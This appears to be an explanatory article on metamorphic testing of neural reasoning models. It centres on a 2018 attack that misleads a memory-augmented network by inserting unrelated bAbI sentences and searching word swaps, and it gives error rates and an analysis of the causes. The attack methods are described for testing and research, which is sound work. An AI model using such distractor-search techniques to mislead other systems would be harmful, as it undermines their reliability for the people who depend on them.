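# Metamorphic testing of neural reasoning and question-answering models

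## What is a metamorphic relation, and what does a violation show?

Metamorphic testing is a method of finding errors in software by comparing a program's outputs on related inputs. Testers use it when they don't know the correct output for an input, or when finding it would take too much work. Computer scientists devised the method for conventional programs, and since about 2018 they have also applied it to neural networks that answer questions about a text, draw conclusions from stated facts, interpret pictures or solve mathematical problems. A typical test adds an unrelated sentence to a short story and asks the model the same question again. The added sentence doesn't change the right answer, so a model that gives a different answer was wrong at least once, and the tester can tell this without knowing the right answer.

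### Testing without an answer key

Every test needs a way to decide whether an output is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. The oracle can be a person, a file of labelled answers or a second program that the tester trusts. Many programs have no practical oracle, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a large road map. A tester can easily confirm that the roads on the returned route exist and connect, but would have to solve the whole problem again to confirm that no shorter route exists.

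In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test programs whose outputs are hard to check. They noticed that testers paid little attention to tests that a program appeared to pass, and they used those tests to create new ones. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two places on a map where every road runs both ways. The shortest distance from c to a must equal the shortest distance from a to c. If the returned route passes through b, the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to the total. In their example, a faulty program returns a distance of 34 from c to a. On a large map, nobody could easily tell whether 34 is right, but running the program on the return journey and the two partial journeys exposes the fault.

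Their paper also describes a faulty program for solving linear equations. Given three equations in three unknowns, it returns (0, 0, 1/3), which can be confirmed as correct by substitution. The order of the equations does not affect the solution, but when Chen and colleagues swap the second and third equations, the program returns no solution. Checking the original output would not have revealed the error.

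According to Segura, Towey and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic testing*, the method's key strength is that a tester can know a program is faulty without being able to tell whether a particular output is correct. By 2018, testers had used it to find bugs in compilers, search engines and driving software. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic Relation Generation*, say it is the only new testing method to enter an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard in two decades.

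### The definition

A metamorphic relation is a rule stating that if inputs are related in a given way, a correct system's outputs must be related in a given way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

Here f is the system under test, R_i is the relation among its inputs and R_o is the relation among its outputs.

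The sine function is a simple example. For every number x, sin(x + π) = −sin(x). The input relation is x₂ = x₁ + π, and the output relation is f(x₂) = −f(x₁). Suppose a program returns 0.8415 for x = 1 and −0.8451 for x = 1 + π. The two outputs should differ only in sign, but they do not, so the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct value of either.

Metamorphic relations also apply to questions about a text, as in this example adapted from *Metamorphic Relation Based Adversarial Attacks on Differentiable Neural Computer* (Chan, Ma and colleagues, 2018). A story reads, "The office is south of the hallway. The kitchen is north of the hallway. The bathroom is north of the kitchen." The question is how to go from the office to the kitchen, and the correct answer is north, then north again. Inserting "Mary journeyed to the hallway" doesn't change the correct answer,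 because Mary's movements don't affect where the rooms are. The input relation is that the new story equals the old one plus a sentence about where somebody went, and the output relation is that the two answers are the same.

The original story with its question is the source input, and the longer story with the same question is the follow-up input. The change that produces the follow-up input is a transformation. This transformation is semantics-preserving because it leaves the correct answer unchanged. The sentence about Mary is a distractor. A violation occurs if the model's two answers differ.

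*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides metamorphic testing into four steps: choose source inputs, build the follow-up inputs, run the system on all of them, and check the outputs against the relation. None of these steps needs a labelled answer, so the number of tests is limited mainly by computing time.

A relation can also involve more than two inputs. For matrices, A×B + A×C = A×(B + C), so checking a matrix multiplication program against this relation takes two source inputs and one follow-up input. Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, tested a model that scores how positive a film review is. They added the same neutral sentence to two reviews and checked that the higher-scoring review still scored higher. From 10,605 reviews they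 could form more than 112 million pairs. Between 4.5% and 10% of the test cases violated the relation, depending on the added sentence.

### Adversarial examples in pictures and in text

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has built or selected to make a model answer wrongly. To define one for question answering, Chan and colleagues imagine an oracle f that is always correct and set it beside the actual model f′. An attacker transforms an input X into X′, and the attack succeeds if

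f(X) = f(X′) but f′(X) ≠ f′(X′)

The formula describes a case where X and X′ have the same correct answer but the model answers them differently, which violates a relation that requires equal answers. It also covers a model that was wrong about X and right about X′, in which case the transformation helped. To say that an attack turned a right answer into a wrong one, a researcher also needs a label for X to check that the model answered it correctly.

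The term "adversarial example" comes from image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r to the pixels of an image x that would make a network assign a label l of their choosing. They minimised the overall size of the change, ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and to every pixel staying within its permitted range. In every network they studied, they found changes that people could barely see. The image classifier AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a method that needs less computation, η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)). It works out whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's error J, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. According to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025),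 in *Position*, robustness to such changes remains largely unsolved, even when the attacker may move each pixel by no more than 8 steps on a scale of 255.

The limit on size matters because it keeps the meaning of the picture the same. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the network answers "dog", the network is correct. Rando and colleagues explain that researchers use a bound on pixel changes as a proxy for visual similarity, since a picture of a cat that has barely changed still shows a cat.

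Words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts. An attacker therefore cannot adjust a word slightly in whichever direction raises the error, so the method used for pixels does not carry over directly to text. Replacing "south" with "north" in the first sentence of the office story is about as small an edit as the text allows, yet it makes the old answer wrong. Replacing words with synonyms is risky too. Chan and colleagues point to an earlier word-substitution attack in which human readers put some of the altered texts in a different class. For text, a metamorphic relation replaces the pixel bound as the reason to believe that the correct answer has stayed the same.

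### Kinds of relation

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers. The most common rule is that the output must stay equivalent, and the second most common is that it must differ. The relations that matter most for question answering and reasoning fall into six kinds, which the office story can illustrate.

| Change | Example | Requirement on the answer |
|---|---|---|
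| Adding irrelevant facts | Insert "Mary journeyed to the hallway" | Same answer |
| Rewriting in an equivalent form | Write "The hallway is north of the office" for the first sentence | Same answer |
| Renaming | Write "library" for "hallway" throughout | Same answer, with any name in it changed to match |
| Reordering | Put the kitchen sentence first | Same answer |
| Making the old answer wrong | Move the office to the east of the hallway | Any answer except "north, north" |
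| Changing facts and recomputing | Move the kitchen to the west of the hallway | The route that a path-finding program computes: north, then west |

Whether a relation holds depends on the task. Reordering sentences does not affect the answer in a description of rooms, but it does in a story where John goes to the garden and then to the kitchen and the question is where he is now. Cho and colleagues note that the synonyms "tallest" and "highest" are interchangeable in a question about buildings, but changing "great" to "superb" in a film review may rightly raise its score. If the model only sorts reviews into positive, neutral and negative, the substitution should make no difference.

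Requiring only that the answer change is a weak check. Once the office has moved east, a model that answers "south, south" passes, although it is still wrong. A solver, a conventional program that computes the correct answer from the changed facts, would catch this error. But the solver is a test oracle, so the method then works only for problems it can handle, such as formal logic or arithmetic.

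### The four cells

Suppose a relation requires equal answers and the question has only one acceptable answer. If the model's two answers differ, at least one is wrong. Matching answers may both be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers agree** | Both answers are correct | Both answers are wrong |
| **Answers differ** | The follow-up answer is wrong | The source answer is wrong; the follow-up answer may be right or wrong |

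Without labels, a tester can see which row a test falls in, but not which column. In an example from the bottom left cell, Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether one statement followed from another. It answered "neutral", meaning that the first statement neither implied nor ruled out the second. After a paraphrase, it answered that the second statement did follow. "Neutral" was correct, but they could not have known that from the violation alone. A tester learns slightly more with yes-or-no questions, because if the two answers differ, exactly one of them is wrong.

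The method cannot detect the errors in the top right cell, where the relation holds but the source answer is wrong. A sine program that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(x + π) = −sin(x), as does one that returns twice the correct value. Real models also make consistent errors like these. Manino and colleagues tested a model that scored a review as positive even though it contained the words "this wretched work falls flat in just about every conceivable area", and that review was not part of any violation. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, about 27% of all tests passed despite a wrong source answer.

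The table also shows the limits of what a tester can infer from a violation rate, the share of tested groups that produce a violation. If 20 out of 100 separate pairs disagree, at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, so the model's error rate on these inputs is at least 10%. It could be far higher, since the model may have given the same wrong answer twice in any number of the 80 pairs that agree. Researchers who have labels can instead report consistent accuracy, the share of groups in which the model answers both inputs correctly. In this example, consistent accuracy cannot exceed 80%.

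This reasoning depends on the relation being true. Chan and colleagues print the sine identity without its minus sign, and a tester using that version would find "violations" in a correct sine program at almost every input. The reasoning also requires either a single acceptable answer or a comparison that recognises all acceptable answers. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I may answer "son" once and "successor" the next time, and both are correct. A violation caused by a faulty transformation or comparison, rather than by a model error, is a false report.

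Even a genuine violation does not show that the transformation caused the error because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, language models can give different responses to identical prompts. The model might have changed its answer even if the sentence about Mary had not been added. One of the two answers is still wrong, but to show that the distractor caused the error, a tester would have to run both inputs repeatedly and compare how often the model fails on each.

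### Random tests and searches for failures

Two testers can apply the same relation to the same model and report very different violation rates, depending on how they choose the inputs. If a tester draws stories and distractors at random, the violation rate estimates how often the model fails on inputs of that sort. An attacker may instead try many distractors on each story and keep one that changes the answer. Suppose each distractor changes the answer 2% of the time, independently of the others. A tester who tries one random distractor per story would then find violations on about 2% of stories, while an attacker who tries 20 per story would find them on about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰).

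In images, the gap between the effects of random and deliberately chosen changes can be much wider. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. When they searched for changes that would mislead a particular network, changes about one-sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. They concluded that such inputs are hard to find by randomly sampling around an image.

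The search is harder for text. Rando and colleagues describe automated search over discrete inputs to language models as extremely inefficient and close to random search. Chan and colleagues picked their distractors at random when they attacked the differentiable neural computer, a neural network that learns to read from and write to a separate memory matrix. They also outlined a greedy version, which would keep swapping words in the added sentences to push the network towards a chosen wrong answer.

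## How were unrelated sentences used to mislead a network with external memory?

In 2018, Chan and colleagues tested whether irrelevant facts would change the answers of the differentiable neural computer (DNC). They took short stories that a trained DNC answered almost perfectly, added sentences from stories of a different kind, and counted the wrong answers. They describe this as the first adversarial attack on a DNC. The network was a natural target because its inventors gave it a separate memory partly to keep stored facts from interfering with each other.

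### How the network works

Most neural networks use the same connections and activity to compute and to store information. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) separated computation from storage in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*. Their differentiable neural computer (DNC) has a controller, which is itself a neural network, and a memory matrix M with N rows of W numbers each. A write head changes the rows, and one or more read heads fetch their contents. They compare the controller to a computer's processor and the matrix to its working memory.

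The DNC reads a story one word at a time. At each step, the controller receives the current word and what the read heads fetched at the previous step. It produces a provisional output υ and control signals that determine where the heads read and write, and what they write and erase. The write head then updates the memory, the read heads fetch from the updated memory, and the network adds the result to the provisional output.

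A head gives every row a weight between 0 and 1, so it does not have to choose a single row. The weights add up to at most 1 and change smoothly with small changes in the control signals. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its error, can therefore train the controller and its use of the memory together.

One way of setting the weights is by content. The controller produces a key k, a list of W numbers, and compares it with every row:

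c[i] = exp(β cos(k, M[i])) / Σⱼ exp(β cos(k, M[j]))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and β sets how sharply the head concentrates on the best match. If three rows have similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 to the key, they receive about 51%, 26% and 23% of the weight when β = 1. When β = 10, the best match receives more than 99%.

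A network can retrieve a fact with a key that matches only part of it. When Graves and colleagues tested a DNC on a map of the London Underground, it used a key that contained a station and a line but no destination. The row it retrieved held the complete link, including the destination.

New facts need free space. The DNC keeps a usage figure u between 0 and 1 for each row. Usage rises when the write head writes to the row, and falls only when a control signal called a free gate releases the row after a read. The DNC sorts the rows from least to most used and gives the j-th row in that order the weight

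aⱼ = (1 − uⱼ) × u₁ × u₂ × … × uⱼ₋₁

Three rows with usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 receive weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.005, so nearly all the new content goes to the emptiest row. If every row is fully used, all the weights are 0, and the DNC has to free a row before it can allocate space again.

The write head blends the two methods:

w = g_w [g_a a + (1 − g_a) c]

The allocation gate g_a sets the balance between free space and content, and the write gate g_w can switch writing off altogether. The head then changes each number in the memory:

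M_new[i, j] = M_old[i, j] (1 − w[i] e[j]) + w[i] v[j]

The controller supplies the erase vector e and the write vector v. If a row has a weight of 1 and every entry of e is 1, the new content replaces the old completely. If the weight is 0.5 instead, the row keeps half the old content and adds half the new. A badly placed write can therefore damage a fact that the network still needs.

Each read head returns a weighted sum of the rows, r = Σᵢ w_r[i] M[i]. The output for the current word is

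y = υ + W_r [r¹; …; rᴿ]

where r¹ to rᴿ are the results from the R read heads and W_r is a matrix that the network learns. The DNC converts y into a probability for each word in its vocabulary and answers with the most probable one.

### The bAbI stories

The stories came from bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) modelled the set on software tests, with each task checking one skill in the simplest possible way. A program simulates a small world, much like a text adventure game, in which people walk between rooms and handle objects. It turns the events into sentences and works out the answers from the state of the world, so nobody has to label them. Anyone who can read the language could in principle score 100%. Weston and colleagues hoped that researchers would design new tasks, perhaps "in an adversarial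 fashion", to break new models.

Chan and colleagues used four of the tasks. The examples below are shorter than the real stories.

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3: three supporting facts | John picks up the apple, walks to the office, then walks to the kitchen and drops it. Where was the apple before the kitchen? | office |
| 15: basic deduction | Mice are afraid of cats. Emily is a mouse. What is Emily afraid of? | cats |
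| 16: basic induction | Lily is a swan, and Lily is white. Greg is also a swan. What colour is Greg? | white |
| 19: path finding | The garden is west of the office. The bathroom is north of the garden. How do you go from the office to the bathroom? | west, north |

The real stories already contain facts irrelevant to the question. A task 15 story, for example, also covers the fears of other kinds of animals. But each story belongs to a single task, so no bAbI training story mixes room directions with the fears of sheep.

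Chan and colleagues attacked a public network that had already been trained on all 20 tasks. *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (Franke, Niehues and Waibel, 2018) had introduced it to fix several weaknesses of the original DNC. Franke and colleagues had noticed that some DNCs learned to answer through the controller alone and hardly used the memory, so during training they blocked random parts of the controller's direct route to the output. They also added a second controller that reads the text backwards, so the network has information about the question while it is still reading the story. The original DNC could retrace the order in which it had written its memory rows, but they removed this ability after finding that it hardly affected the answers. Their network reads its memory by content alone. It has four read heads and a memory of 192 rows of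 64 numbers.

In more than half of the training stories for task 16, the correct colour appears more than once. Franke and colleagues calculated that a network could be right over half the time by counting colour words and guessing, so they added training stories in which all the colours and animals differed. The average error on task 16 fell from about 53% to 0%, and the average over all 20 tasks fell to 0.4%, compared with 16.7% for the original DNC. When Chan and colleagues tested the public network without added sentences, its error rate was 1.6% on task 3 and 0% on tasks 15, 16 and 19. The 0% on task 16 suggests that they used the version trained on the extra stories.

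### Pick-n-Plug and Pick-Permute-Plug

Both attacks combine a story from one task, the attacked task, with sentences from another, the donor task. Chan and colleagues write each attack as a chain of operators, in which each operator works on the result of the one before. Pick-n-Plug has two:

X′ = g_plug(g_pick(X))

The source input X is a story with its question. The pick operator selects sentences S₁, …, S_l from the donor task and returns them with the unchanged source input, as the pair (X, [S₁, …, S_l]). The plug operator inserts the sentences into the story to produce the follow-up input X′. In the experiments, the pick operator took consecutive sentences from a random starting point in a donor story, so that the inserted text would be coherent. It never picked questions.

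Pick-Permute-Plug adds an operator in the middle:

X′ = g_plug(g_permute(g_pick(X)))

The permute operator replaces words in the picked sentences and leaves the original story unchanged. It might turn "Mary journeyed to the hallway" into "Mary journeyed to the office", or replace Mary with John. Chan and colleagues call the replacements synonyms, but "hallway" and "office" have different meanings, so the new sentence describes a different event, which is also irrelevant to the question. Permuting words gives an attacker many more distractors than the donor task contains.

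### A worked example

Chan and colleagues' printed example combines a task 19 story with four sentences from task 3. The story describes six rooms. The office is south of the hallway and north of the garden. The kitchen is north of the hallway and east of the bedroom, and the bathroom is north of the kitchen. The question is how to get from the office to the kitchen.

Two of these facts are enough to answer the question. The office is south of the hallway, so the first step is north, into the hallway. The kitchen is north of the hallway, so the second step is also north. The correct answer is "north, north", and no other route exists because the five statements link the six rooms without forming a loop. The DNC answers correctly when no text is added.

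The test then adds four sentences between the story and the question: John travels to the kitchen, Mary journeys to the hallway, John goes back to the bedroom, and John goes to the garden. These sentences don't change where the rooms are, so the correct answer is still "north, north", but the DNC now answers "south, east". The garden is south of the office, and the story places nothing east of the garden, so the network's answer doesn't lead to any place in the story.

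This may not be a typical result of inserting random sentences. Chan and colleagues also describe a run of Pick-Permute-Plug on the same pair of tasks. They started with four inserted sentences that had failed to mislead the DNC, set in the hallway, the bathroom, the hallway again and the park. They then used brute force to try replacing these four words with words from a set of eight, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations if any word could fill any position. The misleading version they selected used the kitchen, the hallway, the bedroom and the garden. The printed example has the same four places in the same order, so its sentences probably came from this search, although the caption presents it as a Pick-n-Plug attack. The violation is still genuine, but it is weak evidence of how often such insertions succeed.

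### Do the insertions leave the answer unchanged?

Chan and colleagues argue that sentences from one task don't interfere with the information in another. This holds even for tasks 3 and 19, which use the same room names. The movements in task 3 don't change the directions in task 19, and the kitchen's position in task 19 doesn't affect the order in which somebody carried an apple from room to room in task 3.

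Tasks 15 and 16 carry more risk because both contain sentences like "Greg is a swan". If the tasks shared names, an inserted sentence could give an animal a second species and make the question ambiguous. The sample stories in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025), which come from the original bAbI program, share no names between the two tasks. Task 15 uses Emily, Gertrude, Jessica and Winona, who are mice, sheep, wolves or cats. The task 16 sample uses the names Brian, Bernhard, Greg, Julius and Lily and includes swans, rhinos and frogs. Another sample, printed by Franke and colleagues, adds a lion.

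The remaining pairs combine rooms with animals and share no names in these samples. The relation therefore appears to hold for all 12 pairs, though for tasks 15 and 16 it depends on the program's word lists. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* also describes a version of bAbI that expands some lists from 4–6 entries to 100. Anyone running the attack on that version would have to check for overlaps again.

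Pick-Permute-Plug needs to exclude names in the attacked story from its replacement words. Chan and colleagues say that the operator preserves the correct answer because it changes only the inserted sentences. That is true when it changes only places in sentences about movement, such as swapping one room for another in a sentence about Mary. It can fail when the task 15 sentence "Winona is a cat" goes into a task 16 story about Greg the swan. Replacing "Winona" with "Greg" would make Greg both a swan and a cat, and the story would no longer have a clear answer. If the network then changed its answer, the change could be wrongly reported as an error.

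### How often the network failed

Chan and colleagues inserted sentences from each of the four tasks into stories from the other three, which gives 12 pairs. They inserted one, two, three or four sentences, or a full block, meaning everything in the source story up to its first question. They placed the text either before the target story or just before the question. The table shows some of the resulting error rates, in per cent, all for Pick-n-Plug. Chan and colleagues give no comparable rates for Pick-Permute-Plug.

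| Attacked task (error with no insertion) | Donor task | 1 sentence before question | 4 sentences before story | 4 sentences before question | Full block before story | Full block before question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (1.6) | 15 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 21.0 | 22.4 |
| 3 (1.6) | 16 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 23.9 | 26.0 |
| 3 (1.6) | 19 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 20.4 | 12.0 | 26.5 |
| 15 (0) | 3 | 0.7 | 13.6 | 13.9 | 88.4 | 98.5 |
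| 15 (0) | 16 | 1.4 | 24.2 | 23.1 | 56.4 | 60.3 |
| 15 (0) | 19 | 3.3 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| 16 (0) | 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 24.5 | 94.2 |
| 16 (0) | 15 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 27.4 | 12.9 |
| 16 (0) | 19 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| 19 (0) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 10.2 | 51.4 |
| 19 (0) | 15 | 0.9 | 7.15 | 14.8 | 28.6 | 37.0 |
| 19 (0) | 16 | 0.6 | 6.75 | 9.1 | 19.1 | 36.1 |

The network made no errors on tasks 15, 16 and 19 before the insertion, so every error after it is a violation in which the source answer was right and the follow-up answer was wrong. Tasks 15 and 16 have one-word answers, so their error rate after the insertion is also the violation rate, and consistent accuracy is 100% minus that rate. Task 3 is slightly less clear-cut because the network got 1.6% of the answers wrong before the insertion.

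The most damaging short insertion was four task 19 sentences about the positions of rooms, placed before a task 15 question about what an animal fears. It raised the DNC's error rate from 0% to 55%. With one inserted sentence the error rate was 3.3%, with two it was 17.8%, and with three it was 37.5%.

Most short insertions did much less harm. Across the 12 pairs, the median error rate with four sentences inserted before the question was about 8%. A single sentence never raised the error rate above 6.4%, in either position. When task 3 was the donor and the insertion had no more than four sentences, the error rate stayed below 2% for both task 16 and task 19. The printed example pairs task 19 with this donor.

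The error rates for task 19 seem to be percentages of wrong words rather than wrong routes. Franke and colleagues define the error rate as the share of requested words that the network gets wrong, and each route in this task has two words. Some of Chan and colleagues' figures for the task also end in 0.05, which fits 1,000 test questions with 2,000 answer words. If these are word error rates, a rate of 1.75% means the network got between 1.75% and 3.5% of the routes wrong, depending on how often it got both words wrong. The attack was still weak, but these rates may understate how many complete answers were wrong.

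Full blocks had far larger effects. Inserting one from task 3 before the question raised the error rate to 98.5% on task 15 and 94.2% on task 16. Picking one of the four animals or four colours at random would give an error rate of about 75%, so the network can't have been just guessing among the plausible answers. It may have named a room, as it would for a task 3 question.

Chan and colleagues did not limit the number of sentences in a block. The task 19 story printed in the paper has five sentences, so a full block from that task may be only one sentence longer than the largest short insertion. That would help explain why the error rate on task 15 rose only from 55.0% to 65.8%. If the blocks from task 3 were much longer, their length could also explain the jump from 13.9% to 98.5%. The 55.0% error rate is better evidence that a modest addition can mislead the network, because it comes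 from adding exactly four sentences.

The position of the text also mattered, though less consistently. Chan and colleagues report that longer insertions caused more errors just before the question than at the start. This was true in 11 of the 12 full-block comparisons. The exception was task 16 with a block from task 15, where the error rate was 27.4% at the start and 12.9% before the question. With four sentences, the later position caused more errors in nine of the 12 pairs.

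All these rates come from randomly picked sentences, and a search like the brute-force one would probably find more failures. The results also come from testing one trained network on artificial stories with a vocabulary of 156 words, so on their own they are weak evidence about networks trained on ordinary language.

Later researchers ran similar tests on newer models using *BABILong* (2024), a benchmark that hides bAbI facts in long stretches of irrelevant text. In *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?*, Das, Ko and colleagues (2025) used it to test two language models with other kinds of memory. The Recurrent Memory Transformer passes memory from one segment of text to the next, and Mamba condenses earlier text into a state of fixed size. After training on bAbI stories without padding, both were almost perfect on ordinary stories from tasks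 1 and 2, which ask where a person or an object is. Their accuracy fell sharply when irrelevant text lengthened the stories to about 1,000 tokens, or word pieces. On task 1, every model lost more accuracy when the padding resembled bAbI sentences than when it came from books. Das and colleagues also built MemReasoner, which stores the facts in order and can search them repeatedly. It too was trained only on stories without padding, but it averaged 91.6% on task 1 with up to 8,000 tokens of book-padded text.

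## Why did the memory network fail, and did more memory help?

Chan and colleagues offer three explanations for the DNC's errors, all inferred from the error rates. Sentences placed just before the question make the network overwrite facts it still needs. Sentences placed at the start of the story draw it towards irrelevant details. In either position, sentences that carry more information do more harm. Chan and colleagues then ran two further experiments, in which they changed the size of the memory and compared the controller's signals on clean and attacked stories.

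### How well the explanations fit the error rates

As Chan and colleagues say, the effect of position changes with the length of the insertion. Long insertions caused more errors before the question than before the story in most pairs of tasks, but a single sentence did so in only five of the 12 pairs, and two or three sentences did so in seven. But many of the differences are tiny. For example, adding one task 3 sentence to a task 15 story gave an error rate of 0.7% before the question and 0.6% before the story, a difference of one question in 1,000.

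The effect also depends on the task. In task 19 stories, the later position was worse for every donor and every length, but when task 15 sentences were inserted into task 16 stories, the earlier position was worse at every length. If late sentences generally overwrote needed facts, and longer ones overwrote more, the later position should have been worse in task 16 stories for the longest insertions.

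Lack of space is unlikely to explain overwriting in the short stories. The printed path-finding example, including the inserted sentences, has fewer than 80 words and punctuation marks, while the memory has 192 rows. Even if each took its own row, more than half the memory would stay free. Space could matter more in task 3, where, according to *BABILong*, stories contain 4 to 320 facts.

The network could still damage a fact by writing to the wrong row. In a sample story that Franke and colleagues examined, their network put new information in free rows but used content to find an existing row when adding details. A sentence about Mary going to the kitchen might therefore alter the row that holds the kitchen's position. This seems less likely with the most damaging short insertion, which put room directions into stories about animals' fears, because the two kinds of story share no names.

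A fact can also be hard to retrieve even when it is still in memory. In *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers*, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) found two weaknesses in the original DNC's content-based search. The network compares its key with the whole row, including the unknown part that the search is meant to retrieve, which makes the similarity scores unreliable. It also leaves the old content in rows it has marked as free, so later searches can still find it. Inserted sentences would add more rows that compete with the right one. Csordás and Schmidhuber fixed both weaknesses and sharpened the links between successive rows. Together, these changes cut the average error on bAbI by 43%, but they did not test them on stories with inserted text.

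The explanation based on information starts from task 19 sentences such as "The office is east of the garden", which relates the positions of two rooms, whereas "Greg is a swan" describes only Greg. With four inserted sentences, task 19 was the most harmful donor in five of the six comparisons that included it. But Chan and colleagues count one changed attribute per sentence for each of the other three donors, so under this explanation those three should do about equal harm to task 19 stories. Instead, four sentences before the question gave error rates of 1.75% with task 3, 9.1% with task 16 and 14.8% with task 15. The sentences also differ in length. Four like the one about the office contain 28 words, and four like the one about Greg contain 16. Chan and colleagues matched the number of sentences but not the number of words, so they could not separate the effect of information from that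 of length.

### Changing the size of the memory

If the network overwrites facts because it runs out of space, a larger memory should help. The controller's learned weights don't depend on the number of memory rows, so Chan and colleagues could run the same trained controller with memories of different sizes. They list sizes of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the original, or 96 to 6,144 rows. They put task 19 sentences into task 3 stories, and task 3 sentences into task 19 stories. One attack added four sentences before the question, and a stronger one also added four before the story.

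The error rate was lowest with 1.5 or 2 times the original memory, falling by 9% to 24% relative to the original memory. The paper's list of sizes omits 1.5, although the results mention it. When four sentences came before a task 3 question, the lowest error rate was 15.6%, compared with 20.4% for the original memory, so about three-quarters of the errors remained. With still larger memories, the error rate rose until it was higher than with the original memory. The network also got worse on clean stories, starting at smaller memory sizes than under attack.

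Chan and colleagues suggest that the controller could not handle a memory so different from the one it had trained with. This can happen because the formula for finding rows by content gives every row some weight, even an empty one, so each additional row leaves less for the right one. Suppose the right row has a similarity of 0.9 to the key, all the others have a similarity of 0, and the sharpness setting β is 8. The right row then receives 88% of the weight in a memory of 192 rows, 78% with 384 rows and 18% with 6,144.

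Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024), in *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, tested this mechanism on DNCs that had learned to find shortest paths in graphs using 200 rows of memory. When they expanded the memory to 1,000 rows without retraining, accuracy fell to nearly zero for graphs of every size. They then divided β by a constant τ, which concentrates the weights again. With τ = 0.65, the networks recovered most of their accuracy and could solve much larger problems than before, although they did slightly worse on small ones. In *State-Space Constraints Can Improve the Generalisation of the Differentiable Neural Computer* (2021), ordinary DNCs also got considerably worse on most tasks when their memory grew tenfold to 500 rows.

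Chan and colleagues' experiment therefore changed both the free space and the sharpness of the search. The rise in errors at large sizes is poor evidence that more space doesn't prevent errors, because the blurred search could have hidden a benefit. A fairer test would retrain the controller for each size or adjust β. Still, doubling the memory should blur the search only moderately, and most of the errors remained, so a lack of space is unlikely to be their main cause.

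### Comparing the controller's signals

Chan and colleagues also examined how the controller behaves during an attack. They compared three versions of a task 19 story: the clean story, the story with four task 3 sentences added, which left the answer correct, and the story with different place words in those four sentences, which made the answer wrong. For each version, they recorded the read and write keys, the write and erase vectors, and the free, allocation and write gates.

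They compared the keys and vectors by cosine similarity, the same measure that the DNC uses to match a key with a row. For two lists of numbers u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions.

Each gate is a single number at each word, so they compared the sequences of gate values by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

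D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

D(P‖Q) is 0 if P and Q are identical and grows as they move apart. The order matters. For P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), D(P‖Q) is about 0.51 but D(Q‖P) is about 0.37. Chan and colleagues used a normalised version, presumably by rescaling each sequence to add up to 1. If so, the measure would not detect that a gate was half as open at every word.

The signals in the successful attack differed from those in the clean story mainly at the question. The average similarity of the read keys fell from 0.998 during the story to 0.965 during the question, and the divergence of the free gate rose roughly 800-fold, from about 0.000025 to 0.020. The failed attack disturbed the signals less. At the question, its read keys had a similarity of 0.975 to the clean ones, and its free-gate divergence was 0.0025.

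Chan and colleagues conclude that disrupted reading, writing and erasing contribute to the wrong answers. The contrast between story and question only weakly supports this, because the inserted sentences came after the story. The forward controller had received the same words in all three versions up to that point, so only the second controller, which reads the text backwards, could carry any effect of the insertion into the story. Even a harmless insertion would therefore change the signals mostly at the question, as the failed attack did.

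The difference between the failed and successful attacks is more informative, but it comes from one story in three versions. It is also a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. The controller receives what the read heads fetched at the previous word, so retrieving the wrong fact changes the network's later signals. To test for a cause, a researcher could replace the disturbed signals with those from the clean run, one kind at a time, and check whether the right answer returns. Repeating this on many stories would show which signals matter.

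### Stories unlike any in training

The network may instead have failed because the stories were unfamiliar, since no training story mixed two tasks. It could have learned to recognise the task from its vocabulary and apply a routine that works only when the whole story belongs to that task. An insertion would then cause errors even if the network's memory worked perfectly.

This would fit the 98.5% error rate on task 15 after a full block from task 3, though the length of the block probably contributed. Length is a less convincing explanation for the failures after short insertions, because Franke and colleagues trained the network on sequences of up to 800 words. It could therefore handle texts far longer than a story with four extra sentences, though perhaps not for every kind of question.

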